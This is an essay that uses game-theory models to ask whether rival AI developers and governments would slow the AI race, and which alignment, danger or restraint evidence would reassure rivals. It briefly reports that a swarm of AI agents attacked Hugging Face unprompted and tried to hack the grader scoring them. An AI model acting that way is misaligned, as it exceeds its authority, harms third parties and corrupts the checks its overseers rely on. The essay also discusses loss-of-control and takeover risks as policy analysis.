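# Would checkable safety evidence let rival AI developers slow down?

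## What would rival AI developers need to know before slowing down?

A few companies in the United States and a larger number in China compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. This competition, usually called the AI race, rewards speed, which leaves less time to find out whether a new model is safe. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of several leading American companies said publicly that the pace should slow. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* names Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI among them. The obstacles it lists are rivals at home and abroad, the profit motive, and a president who does not want to lose the country's lead over China.

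In a statement on 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company was making "consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". As an example, they said OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost". They proposed shared standards, with limits on how far machine intelligence may get ahead of people.

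Whether a model follows instructions and whether the safeguards around it hold are engineering questions that a company can work on alone, and the answers do not depend on what its rivals do. How long to hold the model back in the meantime is a strategic decision, because the best choice depends on what rivals choose. A company that delays by six weeks keeps its relative position if its competitors do the same, but falls behind if they carry on. In that case the public may not be any safer, because the most capable model may then belong to a developer that took less care.

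This worry predates the present race. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, argued that competition could push companies' spending on safety below the level the companies themselves would like. They count a company as cooperating if it keeps up an acceptable investment in safety, even while it competes hard for customers.

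### Companies and states

Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the contest at the American frontier is largely between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China has far more competitors. Besides DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, Gul lists Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and others with model families of their own. New competitors can also appear with little warning. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026, and by the end of the month the model had climbed into the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. An American company that wanted to know whether "China" was slowing would therefore have to watch dozens of firms, including some it had no reason to watch a month earlier.

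Estimates also differ on how far China trails the United States in AI. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a lag of up to nine months. But El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Bloomberg Businessweek article in Spanish, reports that China is catching up quickly, with Moonshot's Kimi K3 almost matching Anthropic's most advanced model in July.

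Governments can restrain a race between companies. Courts can make a firm pay for harm it causes, regulators can keep a product off the market, and a legislature could in principle impose the same speed limit on every company. Askell and colleagues think that pressures like these explain why drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety. They expect the pressures to be weaker for AI, and a catastrophe could be too large for any company to pay for. The law can also obstruct a slowdown, since an agreement among competitors to slow down may violate antitrust rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepted that some useful coordination between companies is legally difficult and would need the government's support.

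If Washington and Beijing agreed to slow down, no court could reliably hold either of them to it, so each would have to satisfy itself that the other was complying. A government that comes second also fears for its security, whereas a company that does so loses sales it may win back. Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that latecomers often do better than pioneers, partly because they can use what the leader has already worked out. Even a call to slow down can look like an attempt to get ahead. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) reports Chinese concern that American AI leaders are coordinating to stop China from catching up. The suspicion is easy to understand, because Amodei wants a slower pace at home together with tighter limits on the chips that reach China.

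The two races also constrain each other. Amodei wrote that American companies can slow only by as much as their lead over China allows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Qian thinks the perceived threat drives policy more than the measured gap does. If so, better benchmarks alone will not reassure policymakers. El Financiero reported that neither government seemed willing to slow down in mid-October, but by November the White House had taken [steps towards an incident hotline with China](#), which Amodei welcomed.

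### Three things a rival might want to know

Before deciding whether to slow down, a developer might want to know whether a rival's model is aligned, meaning that the model reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is watching. Alignment evidence is evidence on this question, such as a report from outside testers who gave a new model thousands of chances to cheat on its tasks, many with no visible monitoring, and found that it never cheated.

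Or the developer might ask whether models of this kind are dangerous. Danger evidence is evidence that a model, or a kind of model, can cause grave harm or escape human control. The obvious example from 2026 came in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Amodei, the agents went after targets without being asked to and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance.

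A developer would also need to know what its rival is actually doing. On the same day as OpenAI's statement, Anthropic announced that it was postponing pretraining, the first stage of building its latest model, from November to January. Confirmation that the training run had not started would be restraint evidence, which is evidence of what a developer is or is not doing.

A developer could know any one of these things without knowing the others. Even if it were certain that its rival's model was aligned, the rival might still be racing. An aligned model does what the rival wants, so its alignment would do little to reassure a competitor and even less to reassure a hostile state. OpenAI goes further and holds that even perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is far enough beyond human understanding, and so could still be dangerous.

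Evidence of danger has the opposite weakness, because it can apply to the whole industry and still reveal little about a particular rival. Amodei argued that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, since milder incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He may be right, but a company that accepts his argument still does not know whether its rival's newest model has the same fault, or whether the rival has slowed down after reading the same reports, so both companies could be frightened and still not slow down.

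A pause is also hard to interpret. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, connects OpenAI's pause with a series of security incidents, whereas Anthropic said that no incident caused its delay. An outsider who knew only that both companies had stopped training could not have told which one had found a problem.

A postponed training run doesn't show how much a developer has slowed down overall. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay, which will make up some of the lost time. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified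 tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Anthropic may therefore be going slower than it could but still faster than it did last year. A rival would want to know how fast Anthropic would have gone without the delay, but nobody can observe that directly.

### Private confidence and checkable evidence

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "I believe it is possible to build AI safely," and added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe differently. His confidence may be well founded, since the head of a developer presumably sees test results and internal arguments that outsiders do not. But his statement gives rivals little they can check. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei explains neither why he believes AI can be built safely nor why he expects Anthropic to notice if that stopped being true.

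A sceptical rival has to allow that the developer may be bluffing, or may be sincere but wrong about safety. Askell and colleagues warned that safety may be extremely hard to measure, even for people who understand a system's technical details, because neural networks are difficult to interpret and nobody can try every possible input. A rival also can't easily tell from the outside whether the developer's confidence is justified.

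Evidence is checkable when a sceptical outsider, above all a rival, can confirm it without relying on the developer's word. Publishing evidence does not make it checkable. OpenAI recently published commercially sensitive figures for the perplexity of its models over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better), and OpenAI treats it as the nearest thing to an IQ score for models. InfoCom reports that the figures come from OpenAI's internal code and that third parties cannot verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A rival would therefore have to take the figures on trust, and even accurate figures would show it only part of OpenAI's progress.

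METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace is better evidence, because outsiders made it using internal data and interviews with staff, and the result was unflattering for a company that was calling for a slowdown. But Anthropic invited METR in and supplied the data, so a rival that accepts the estimate has to trust METR's judgement and trust that Anthropic gave METR a complete picture.

Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. They can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow, he wrote in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Evaluators would mainly be checking the company's conduct. They have a fair chance of finding out whether a large training run has begun, but it is harder to establish whether the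 finished model is aligned, and the company's own staff may not know.

### The stag hunt

Game theory is the mathematical study of strategic choices. The players here are developers or governments, and each has choices such as slowing or racing. Payoffs are numbers that express how much a player values each combination of choices. They include everything the player cares about, such as avoiding a catastrophe, so the theory doesn't require players to be greedy. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice, though the outcome can be bad for everyone.

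The simplest relevant game comes from a story in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* of 1755. A group of hunters can catch a deer only if each man keeps to his post. A hare runs past one of them. Rousseau had no doubt that the man would chase it and, having caught it, would care very little that his companions had lost the deer.

Game theorists usually reduce the party to two hunters and make the animal a stag. Suppose half a stag feeds a hunter for four days and a hare feeds him for one. A hunter who waits for the stag gets his half if his partner also waits and nothing if his partner leaves, while a hunter who leaves to chase a hare is certain to catch one. There are therefore two equilibria, one in which both wait for the stag and one in which both chase hares, and both hunters prefer the first. But a hunter will chase a hare if he thinks his partner has left, or even if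 he thinks his partner suspects *him* of leaving. With these numbers, he should wait if he thinks the chance of his partner waiting is above one in four, because at one in four, waiting brings an average of one day's food, the same as a hare.

This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma, in which each side does best to cooperate if the other does, and to look after itself if the other won't. Whether the AI race is such a game depends on the developers' real payoffs, which we can't learn from the hunting story, but the story does help show how the kinds of evidence differ. Restraint evidence is like a clear view of the other hunter at his post. It changes a developer's estimate of whether its rival will hold back, but not the payoffs. Danger evidence changes the payoffs by making it less attractive to race ahead. Alignment evidence also changes the payoffs, but not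 obviously in favour of waiting, since a developer who learns that the technology is safe has no new reason to slow down.

Askell and colleagues similarly distinguish trust, meaning one side's confidence that the other will cooperate, from each side's incentives. They add that the two affect each other. If both hunters hear about the diseased hares, and each knows the other has heard, each has more reason to expect his partner to stay.

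It is harder to tell whether an AI developer is cooperating than whether a hunter is at his post. Askell and colleagues acknowledge, as limits of their own model, that companies can cooperate by degrees, neglect safety without meaning to, and disagree about whether someone has kept an agreement. A rival looking at Anthropic in December 2026 would find the main training run on hold and the smaller experiments still going. According to UA.News, dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities to safety and security work, with more than a hundred other employees to follow. The rival would have to decide whether all this counts as cooperating.

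## Is the AI race an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma?

Rousseau's hunters had a reason to stay at their posts if they trusted each other, but in a prisoner's dilemma each player has a reason to betray the other even with that trust. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation. Its name comes from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both keep silent than if both betray. If the AI race has this form, each developer does better by racing, whether its rival races or slows, although both would prefer that both slowed.

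If the AI race is an assurance game, evidence that a rival is holding back can be enough to make a developer slow down. In a prisoner's dilemma, the developer learns from it only that the rival will be easy to overtake. Such evidence could still help there, but only as part of something stronger, such as an agreement with penalties for breaking it.

Whether the AI race is an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma depends on what a developer would do if it *knew* that its rival had slowed down. Developers' calls for everyone to slow down don't settle the question, because players in either game would like that.

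### A base example

In this example, two equally matched developers compete for a prize worth 100. If both race or both slow down, each has an even chance of winning and so expects 50. If only one races, its chance of winning rises to 80%, so it expects 80 and the other expects 20. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Those figures don't include the risk of a disaster, which would leave both developers with 0. Suppose the probability of disaster is 5% if both slow, 50% if one races and 60% if both race. Each developer's expected payoff is its figure multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. A lone racer, for instance, has a 50% chance of keeping its 80, so its expected payoff is 40.

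| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows | 47.5 each | Developer 10, rival 40 |
| Developer races | Developer 40, rival 10 | 20 each |

If the rival slows, the developer gets 47.5 by slowing and 40 by racing, so it should slow. If the rival races, it gets 10 by slowing and 20 by racing, so it should race. This is an assurance game, with one equilibrium in which both slow and a much worse one in which both race.

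If a lone racer would cause a disaster with a probability of 30% instead of 50%, and nothing else changes, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing against a rival that slows is then worth 70% of 80, or 56, which beats the 47.5 from slowing. Racing is still the better reply to a rival that races, at 20 against 14 for slowing. The game changes at a risk of about 41%, where 80 times the chance of avoiding disaster equals 47.5. Below that risk, a developer would race even if it were certain that its rival had slowed.

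A bigger prize for racing alone can also turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma. If the risk is again 50% but a lone racer is certain to win the whole 100, it can expect 50 from racing, slightly more than the 47.5 from slowing.

Slowing is worthwhile only if racing adds to the risk of disaster. A developer who thinks the chance of disaster is 90% at any pace expects a payoff of 8 from racing and 5 from slowing if the rival slows, and 5 from racing and 2 from slowing if the rival races. So this developer would want to race whatever the rival does, despite thinking that disaster is very likely.

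### The case for an assurance game

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue against a US crash programme to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, before China does. They grant the assumptions that make such a programme attractive, namely that ASI gives its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. But they argue that, on these same assumptions, a country that raced would face three dangers.

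The first is war. If ASI could make China's nuclear deterrent useless, China would have reason to attack American data centres before the project finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this. China might not understand what ASI could do, but then it would not be racing. The United States might keep the project secret, but that is unlikely because the project would need so much construction and electricity. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, in which case the race would be so close that the United States would have no lead to use for safety work.

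The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman argue that ASI would probably be decisive only if its capabilities improved too fast for other countries to respond. Researchers would then have very little time to work out how to control it, and a race would give governments a reason to move resources away from that work. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is in general.

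The third danger remains even if control succeeds. The few people in charge of the ASI would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. An American victory could therefore destroy the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

All three dangers reduce what a country can expect from racing alone, which is the 40 in the base example. If they reduce it far enough, each country prefers mutual restraint and races only because it expects the other to. Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma. (The payoff table they print actually makes cooperation the best choice whatever the rival does. Swapping the two cells in which the players choose differently would give the game that they describe in words.)

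A government could fear ASI and still build it. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds ASI. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build ASI instead, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It will build ASI because 10% is the smaller risk. That choice depends on the 20% estimate. If inspections lowered it to 5%, the same government with the same priorities would hold back.

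The argument is strongest for states that expect a decisive military advantage. It is weaker for a company that hopes to sell more software than its competitors, because the company doesn't expect anyone to bomb its data centres. Even for states, the third danger may do little to deter a leader who expects to control the ASI and might see the concentration of power as a benefit.

The 2026 essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a similar conclusion with simpler assumptions. It responds to a racing supporter's claim, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." The essay compares how a developer fares if it alone builds superintelligence with how it fares if nobody does. If we assign a value of zero to nobody building it, building alone is better only when the chance of success times the value of winning exceeds the chance of disaster times the harm from disaster.

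The answer therefore depends on how bad disaster is compared with how good winning is. If the two are equally large, building alone stops being worthwhile when the risk of disaster reaches 50%. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Many people who worry about human extinction would say disaster is at least nine times as bad as winning is good, so they could prefer a mutual pause even if they thought disaster was unlikely.

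The cost of coming second appears nowhere in this calculation. Fear of losing is a reason to race against a rival that is racing, but when the rival has stopped there is nobody to lose to. The 41% switch point in the base example doesn't depend on the 20 that the slower developer expects either. (That figure does affect how much trust a developer needs before it slows.)

The comparison favors restraint more than the base example does in one respect. If nobody builds superintelligence, it cannot cause a disaster, so the whole risk counts against building. But the companies calling for a slowdown in 2026 want to keep building at a lower pace, so some of the risk would remain. For them, only the risk that slowing down would remove counts against full speed, and that may be much smaller than the total.

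### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), model a contest between two countries in which being ahead matters most. Each country's security equals its own AI capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times its rival's capability. The coefficient measures how much the rival's strength hurts. Alignment work slows capability growth, so a country that stops to make its AI safer loses security if its rival carries on. Both countries therefore cut alignment to the lowest workable level. Catalini and colleagues think the same logic applies to competing AI companies when relative position matters most to them.

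The conclusion follows from the formula, but the formula has no term for disaster. Catalini and colleagues justify this omission by saying that the threat of domination is immediate while the threat from misaligned AI lies in the future. That may well describe how many governments think, but it is harder to defend as a description of their interests, because AI does not make a government more secure if it destroys that government.

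Calling this game a prisoner's dilemma is also a problem because both countries can do better when both race than when both slow. Suppose slowing gives each country a capability of 6 and racing gives each 10. With a rivalry coefficient of 0.5, each country's score is its own capability minus half its rival's, so each scores 3 if both slow and 5 if both race. Mutual racing leaves both worse off on this measure only when the coefficient is above 1, meaning that a rival's capability hurts a country more than its own helps. Otherwise, racing is harmful only in comparison with what would be best for the world.

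Despite its title, the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a model that can produce either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, and exactly one of them will develop AGI first. The winner gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If the countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by c, which represents the shared risk of disaster.

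A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain of 0.5 − x. Winning instead of losing is worth A − B. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, if c is the larger. We can put the base example into these terms by setting A at 100, B at 0 and x at 0.2. The left-hand side is then 30. Racing alone also increases the expected loss from disaster, from 2.5 to 40, so the extra cost is 37.5. That is more than 30, and so the base example is an assurance game, though not by a wide margin.

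Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which AGI might or might not arrive in each of many rounds, and the countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. These earnings matter even more for companies, which have to sell models along the way. In the base example, a developer that races alone for the final prize does worse by 7.5. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in a given round, the expected loss is only 0.75 per round. If the lone racer also earned an extra 1 from sales whenever AGI failed to arrive, it would gain an average of 0.9 per round, which is more than the expected loss, so it would do better by racing. Two companies that both fear the outcome of the race could therefore still be in a prisoner's dilemma over this year's products. Sales can also favor slowing down, if customers reward caution enough to make the slower pace more profitable.

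Tan (2025) makes a tougher argument in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a direct reply to the RAND model. Abraham and colleagues model countries choosing before the race begins, whereas Tan assumes the players are already racing and each takes the other's acceleration for granted. A player that waits will either be dominated by a successful rival or suffer the disaster that the rival causes. The disaster harms the player equally whether it waited or not, so the harm doesn't affect the decision, however large it is. Tan describes a "suicide region" of conditions in which rational players deploy AGI although they expect the result to be worse than nothing. A worse disaster makes this region larger, because it reduces the value of the outcome without giving either player a reason to stop.

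The same cancellation occurs in one half of the RAND model. If the rival accelerates, a country loses c whatever it does, so it should accelerate too. The disagreement is about the other half, where the rival holds back, which Tan leaves out because he treats the rival's acceleration as a fact. His players remain in the equilibrium where both accelerate, and the danger alone gives neither a reason to stop. But real developers can choose whether to accelerate, as OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's postponed training run show. If one developer decided to hold back and could prove it, the other would no longer be in the situation Tan describes.

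The cancellation also requires the danger to be the same with one racer as with two. In the base example, a second racer raises the risk from 50% to 60%. This increase makes little difference when disaster is valued at 0. But suppose a developer values disaster at −120 because it cares about more than losing the prize. If its rival races, slowing is now worth −50 and racing −52, so the developer should still slow down. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their game would change if two racers created more danger than one, and nobody knows how large this effect is. If the first reckless project would almost certainly cause the disaster on its own, Tan is right that a second developer gains nothing by staying out.

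In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) found that adding to a model risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology, could create conditions for cooperation.

### Five things that make cooperation easier

The race may be hard or easy to slow in either game. Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make a company more willing to cooperate, and each corresponds to a number in the base example.

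| Factor | Meaning | Base example |
|---|---|---|
| High Trust | The company thinks its rival is likely to cooperate | The probability that the rival slows |
| Shared Upside | Both do well if both cooperate | 47.5 |
| Low Exposure | A company loses little if it cooperates alone | 10 |
| Low Advantage | A company gains little by exploiting a rival that cooperates | 40 |
| Shared Downside | Both do badly if neither cooperates | 20 |

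Shared Upside and Low Advantage determine whether a developer should slow when its rival does, which depends on how the payoff from slowing (47.5) compares with the payoff from racing (40). Low Exposure and Shared Downside matter when the rival might race. If a developer that slowed alone got 18 instead of 10, slowing would be a much smaller gamble, but the game would still be an assurance game.

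Laws and regulations mostly affect Low Advantage. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a lone racer has a 30% chance of causing disaster and an expected payoff of 56. If a regulator imposed an expected penalty of 10 on every racer, that payoff would fall to 46, less than the 47.5 from slowing. If the rival also raced, the developer would expect 10 from racing and 14 from slowing. It would therefore slow whatever its rival did, without needing evidence about the rival. This solution is attractive for companies that answer to the same regulator, but not for the United States and China, which have no common regulator.

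Sharing the prize helps meet both Low Advantage and Low Exposure. Suppose the winner must give the loser a quarter of the 100. Ignoring the risk of disaster, a lone racer now expects 65 instead of 80, and the developer that slowed expects 35 instead of 20. With the same 30% risk, racing alone is worth 45.5, again less than slowing. Tan doubts that fear will slow developers, but he thinks either prize-sharing or liability for damage could eliminate his suicide region if large enough.

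Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be hardest when the leading developers are close together, because ignoring safety for a short time could then be enough to take the lead. They cite OpenAI's 2018 promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A promise like this would prevent a race at the end if rivals believed it and could agree on which projects were safety-conscious.

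They also point out that a stag hunt is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma. Any change to the payoffs or to the players' trust that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but some changes solve only the stag hunt. The clearest example is greater trust, which can be enough to solve a stag hunt but can never solve a single-round prisoner's dilemma.

### When the players disagree about the game

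The arguments on both sides are mostly sound, given their assumptions. Katzke and Futerman assume that racing creates enormous danger, even for the winner, while Catalini and colleagues assume that winning is what matters. They disagree about how much danger racing adds and how much a winner would gain, and more game theory will not settle either question. Askell and colleagues note that the AI race may have no finish line. Companies would then keep competing to stay ahead, and a lead that a rival can win back is worth less than a permanent one. Someone who expects the first AGI to give its owner lasting control over everyone else will think winning is worth far more.

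All the models so far also assume that both players are in the same game, but differences between the players can be decisive. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation of their model, since countries may have different payoffs or draw different conclusions from the same information.

Suppose two developers agree about everything except the chance that a lone racer causes disaster, which one puts at 50% and the other at 30%. The worried developer is in the assurance game of the base example and prefers to slow if its rival does. The sceptical developer is in a prisoner's dilemma, because even if its rival slows, it expects 56 from racing and only 47.5 from slowing too. If the worried developer knows what its rival believes, it will expect the rival to race and will race as well, leaving both with 20. One sceptic is enough to start the race, and any of the three or four leading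 companies in the United States, or the many more in China, could be one.

The players can also agree about the risk but disagree about the payoff from racing alone. Two companies might both put that payoff at 80, while their governments, which are more worried about military power, put it at 100. At a 50% risk, the companies are in an assurance game and the governments are in a prisoner's dilemma. Executives might then be sincere in saying that they would slow down if their rivals did, but officials in Washington or Beijing might still refuse to let them.

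The sceptical developer in the earlier example prefers both developers slowing (a payoff of 47.5) to both racing (20), so it might sign an enforceable agreement. But even if the worried developer opened its data centres to inspectors and proved beyond doubt that it had stopped training, that would not persuade the sceptic to slow, because the sceptic would still expect to gain 8.5 by racing.

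## Why would a developer that prefers to slow down race anyway?

One developer that doubts the danger is enough to start a race, but a race can also start when no developer doubts it. Two developers in the base example's assurance game may both hope that everyone slows down and still race, because neither is sure enough that the other will slow down.

### How sure does a developer have to be?

Slowing down is a gamble on the rival. If the rival slows too, the developer gets 47.5 instead of the 40 it would get by racing, a gain of 7.5. If the rival races, the developer gets 10 instead of 20, a loss of 10. Let p be the probability that the rival slows. Slowing is the better choice if

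7.5p > 10(1 − p)

which means that p must be above 10/17.5, or about 57%. This is the trust threshold, the lowest probability that a rival will slow at which slowing is the better choice. A developer that gives its rival even odds of slowing should therefore race, although it would get more than twice as much if both slowed as if both raced.

The threshold is lower if a developer loses less by slowing alone. If a developer that slowed alone got 18 instead of 10, it would risk 2 to gain 7.5, and a 21% chance of the rival slowing would be enough to justify slowing.

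The threshold also depends on how dangerous the developer thinks racing is. The table varies only the chance that a lone racer causes a disaster and keeps the base example's other numbers.

| Chance that a lone racer causes a disaster | Trust threshold |
|---|---|
| 60% | 44% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 45% | 72% |
| 42% | 88% |
| Below about 41% | None (the developer races whatever its rival does) |

Two well-informed people could easily disagree about whether the danger is 42% or 50%. But to choose to slow down, the one who says 42% needs to be almost certain that the rival will slow down too, while the one who says 50% needs only somewhat better than even odds.

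More rivals make the test harder. If a single racer is enough to spoil the slowdown, and three rivals decide independently, each of them must be about 83% likely to slow before the chance that all three do reaches 57%. With five rivals the figure is 89%. (Real developers read the same news and watch each other, so their decisions are not independent, and the true requirement is probably lower.)

Developers and governments have little to base these probabilities on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but finds limited evidence on how well these work in the long run. It also warns that countries may feel they have to choose between safety and capability, particularly if they believe others are not taking comparable measures.

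### How a small doubt spreads

A country that arms to protect itself makes its neighbours feel less safe, so they arm too, and all of them end up worse off. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. The dilemma is worst when outsiders can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, a familiar problem in AI. A developer that trains a larger model to study its dangers needs the same chips as one that wants to win the race, and ends up with much the same model.

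The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the dilemma in the 1970s as a stag hunt. According to Baliga and Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), he thought the spiral arose partly because the players did not understand it. Baliga and Sjöström find this unsatisfying, because if both sides know they are in a stag hunt, it isn't clear why rational players couldn't simply refrain from arming.

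Andrew Kydd's 1997 answer was that neither side knows what the other wants. His model has "greedy" states, which want war, and "security seekers", which want peace. In the base example, a small doubt about the rival doesn't make the developer race. If 8% of possible rivals are greedy and the rest would slow down, the developer is 92% sure that its rival will slow down. That is far above the 57% it needs, so it slows down too.

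Baliga and Sjöström show that a small doubt about the other side can lead everyone to arm when players differ by degrees in how inclined they are to arm, instead of falling into two groups. A few players will arm whatever happens. Others are nearly as inclined to arm, and they do so because they might be facing one of those few. That gives slightly less inclined players a reason to arm, and so on. Under some conditions, the only equilibrium is one in which everybody arms, even though each player thinks it extremely unlikely that the other is truly aggressive.

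The same thing can happen in the base example. Suppose developers' estimates of the danger from a lone racer range evenly from 39% to 59%, and each developer knows its own estimate but not its rival's. About 8% of developers put the danger below the 41% switch point and will race whatever their rivals do. A developer whose estimate is 41.5% or less would need to be at least 92% sure that its rival will slow down. It knows about the 8%, so it races as well. That brings the share racing to 13%, which is enough to make slightly more worried developers race too. The share rises to 16%, then 18%, then 20%. It reaches 36% after eight more steps and 100% after another four. A developer can work out all these steps in advance and start racing straight away.

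The average developer in this example would have slowed down if it thought the chance of its rival racing was below two in five. Instead it races, even though only one developer in twelve wanted to race.

But a slightly different starting point gives a very different result. If the estimates range from 40% to 60% instead, only 3% of developers would race regardless, and the spread can stop when about 7% are racing. Racing keeps spreading only if enough developers are close to switching to it. Baliga and Sjöström call their version of this requirement the multiplier condition. It holds only if players are unsure both how the other side ranks the outcomes and *how much* it gains or loses from each. AI developers seem to be in this position, since they rarely put numbers on these gains and losses in public.

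Baliga and Sjöström cite the rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War, which historians often blame on mutual distrust more than on any wish to fight. They also quote a 1999 report that people in India often said Pakistan "understands" that India had no hostile designs on it, while many in Pakistan feared for their nation's survival.

### Why a claim to be careful carries little weight

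A developer's claim that it is careful and will slow down may not reassure its rival, because the developer gains from the rival's restraint whatever it plans to do itself. Game theorists call such a claim "cheap talk" because anyone can make it freely and it commits nobody to anything. If the claim persuades the rival to slow, a careful developer that also slows gets 47.5 instead of 10, and the sceptic of the previous section, who intends to race, gets 56 instead of 20. Their gains are almost identical, so both have the same reason to say that safety comes first. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that this makes communication particularly difficult in a stag hunt.

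Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is careful and will slow down, but would slow down itself only if the chance were at least 57%. If careful and careless developers all claim to be careful, the claim leaves the estimate at 50%. It would raise the estimate to 57% only if at least a quarter of careless developers didn't make the claim, and it's hard to see why they would hold back.

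A careless developer may even make the claim sincerely, because a company that tests its model lightly will find few faults.

Baliga and Sjöström do find a case in which talk works. Their model has three kinds of player. A "very tough" player always arms. A "normal" player arms only if it is almost sure that the other side will. A "fairly tough" player wants to do whatever the other side does, so it cares most about finding out what that will be. Each player can call itself a dove, which gives it the best chance that the other side won't arm but leaves it unsure, or a hawk, which removes the uncertainty but makes the other side more likely to arm. In equilibrium, the fairly tough player calls itself a hawk, and the normal and very tough players both call themselves doves.

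So the message still doesn't distinguish the most peaceful players from the most aggressive. It helps because the most aggressive are rare, so most players who claim to be peaceful are telling the truth. If the most aggressive are rare enough, talk can cut the chance of an arms race from certainty to nearly zero. But such talk offers little reassurance to a developer that believes many of its rivals would race regardless, and it is useless in a prisoner's dilemma.

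The historical record is mixed too. Germany refused Britain's proposal for a "naval holiday" in 1913, a pause in building warships. In 1935 Germany agreed to keep its fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's. The British knew they couldn't easily assess Hitler's strength but thought the risk worth taking. Hitler had no intention of keeping his word. The 1963 test ban treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union turned out much better, and Baliga and Sjöström suggest that both sides may have been sincere.

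### When each developer trusts its own model more

So far, each developer has thought its own racing as dangerous as its rival's. Suppose instead that each puts the risk of disaster at 10% if it races alone, 50% if the rival races alone and 45% if both race. The prize and the chances of winning stay the same.

If the rival slows, racing is now worth 90% of 80, or 72, while slowing is worth 47.5. If the rival races, racing is worth 55% of 50, or 27.5, while slowing is worth 10. Each developer therefore races whatever the other does, although both would prefer to get 47.5 by slowing together than 27.5 by racing. Their confidence in themselves has turned an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, so even perfect proof that the rival has stopped would not give either developer a reason to slow.

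Each developer can even regard its own racing as a public service, because it expects a 50% risk of disaster if only its rival races and a 45% risk if both do.

The two developers' estimates can't both be right. If the first developer's model carries a 10% risk, the second is wrong to put it at 50%. Both may also be wrong about their own risk. If a developer judged its own racing as harshly as its rival's, racing alone would be worth only 40 to it, and it would slow if it were 70% sure that its rival would too (assuming the risk from both racing stays at 45%). Evidence of the rival's restraint could make a difference only if the developer's estimate of its own risk rose from 10% to above 41%.

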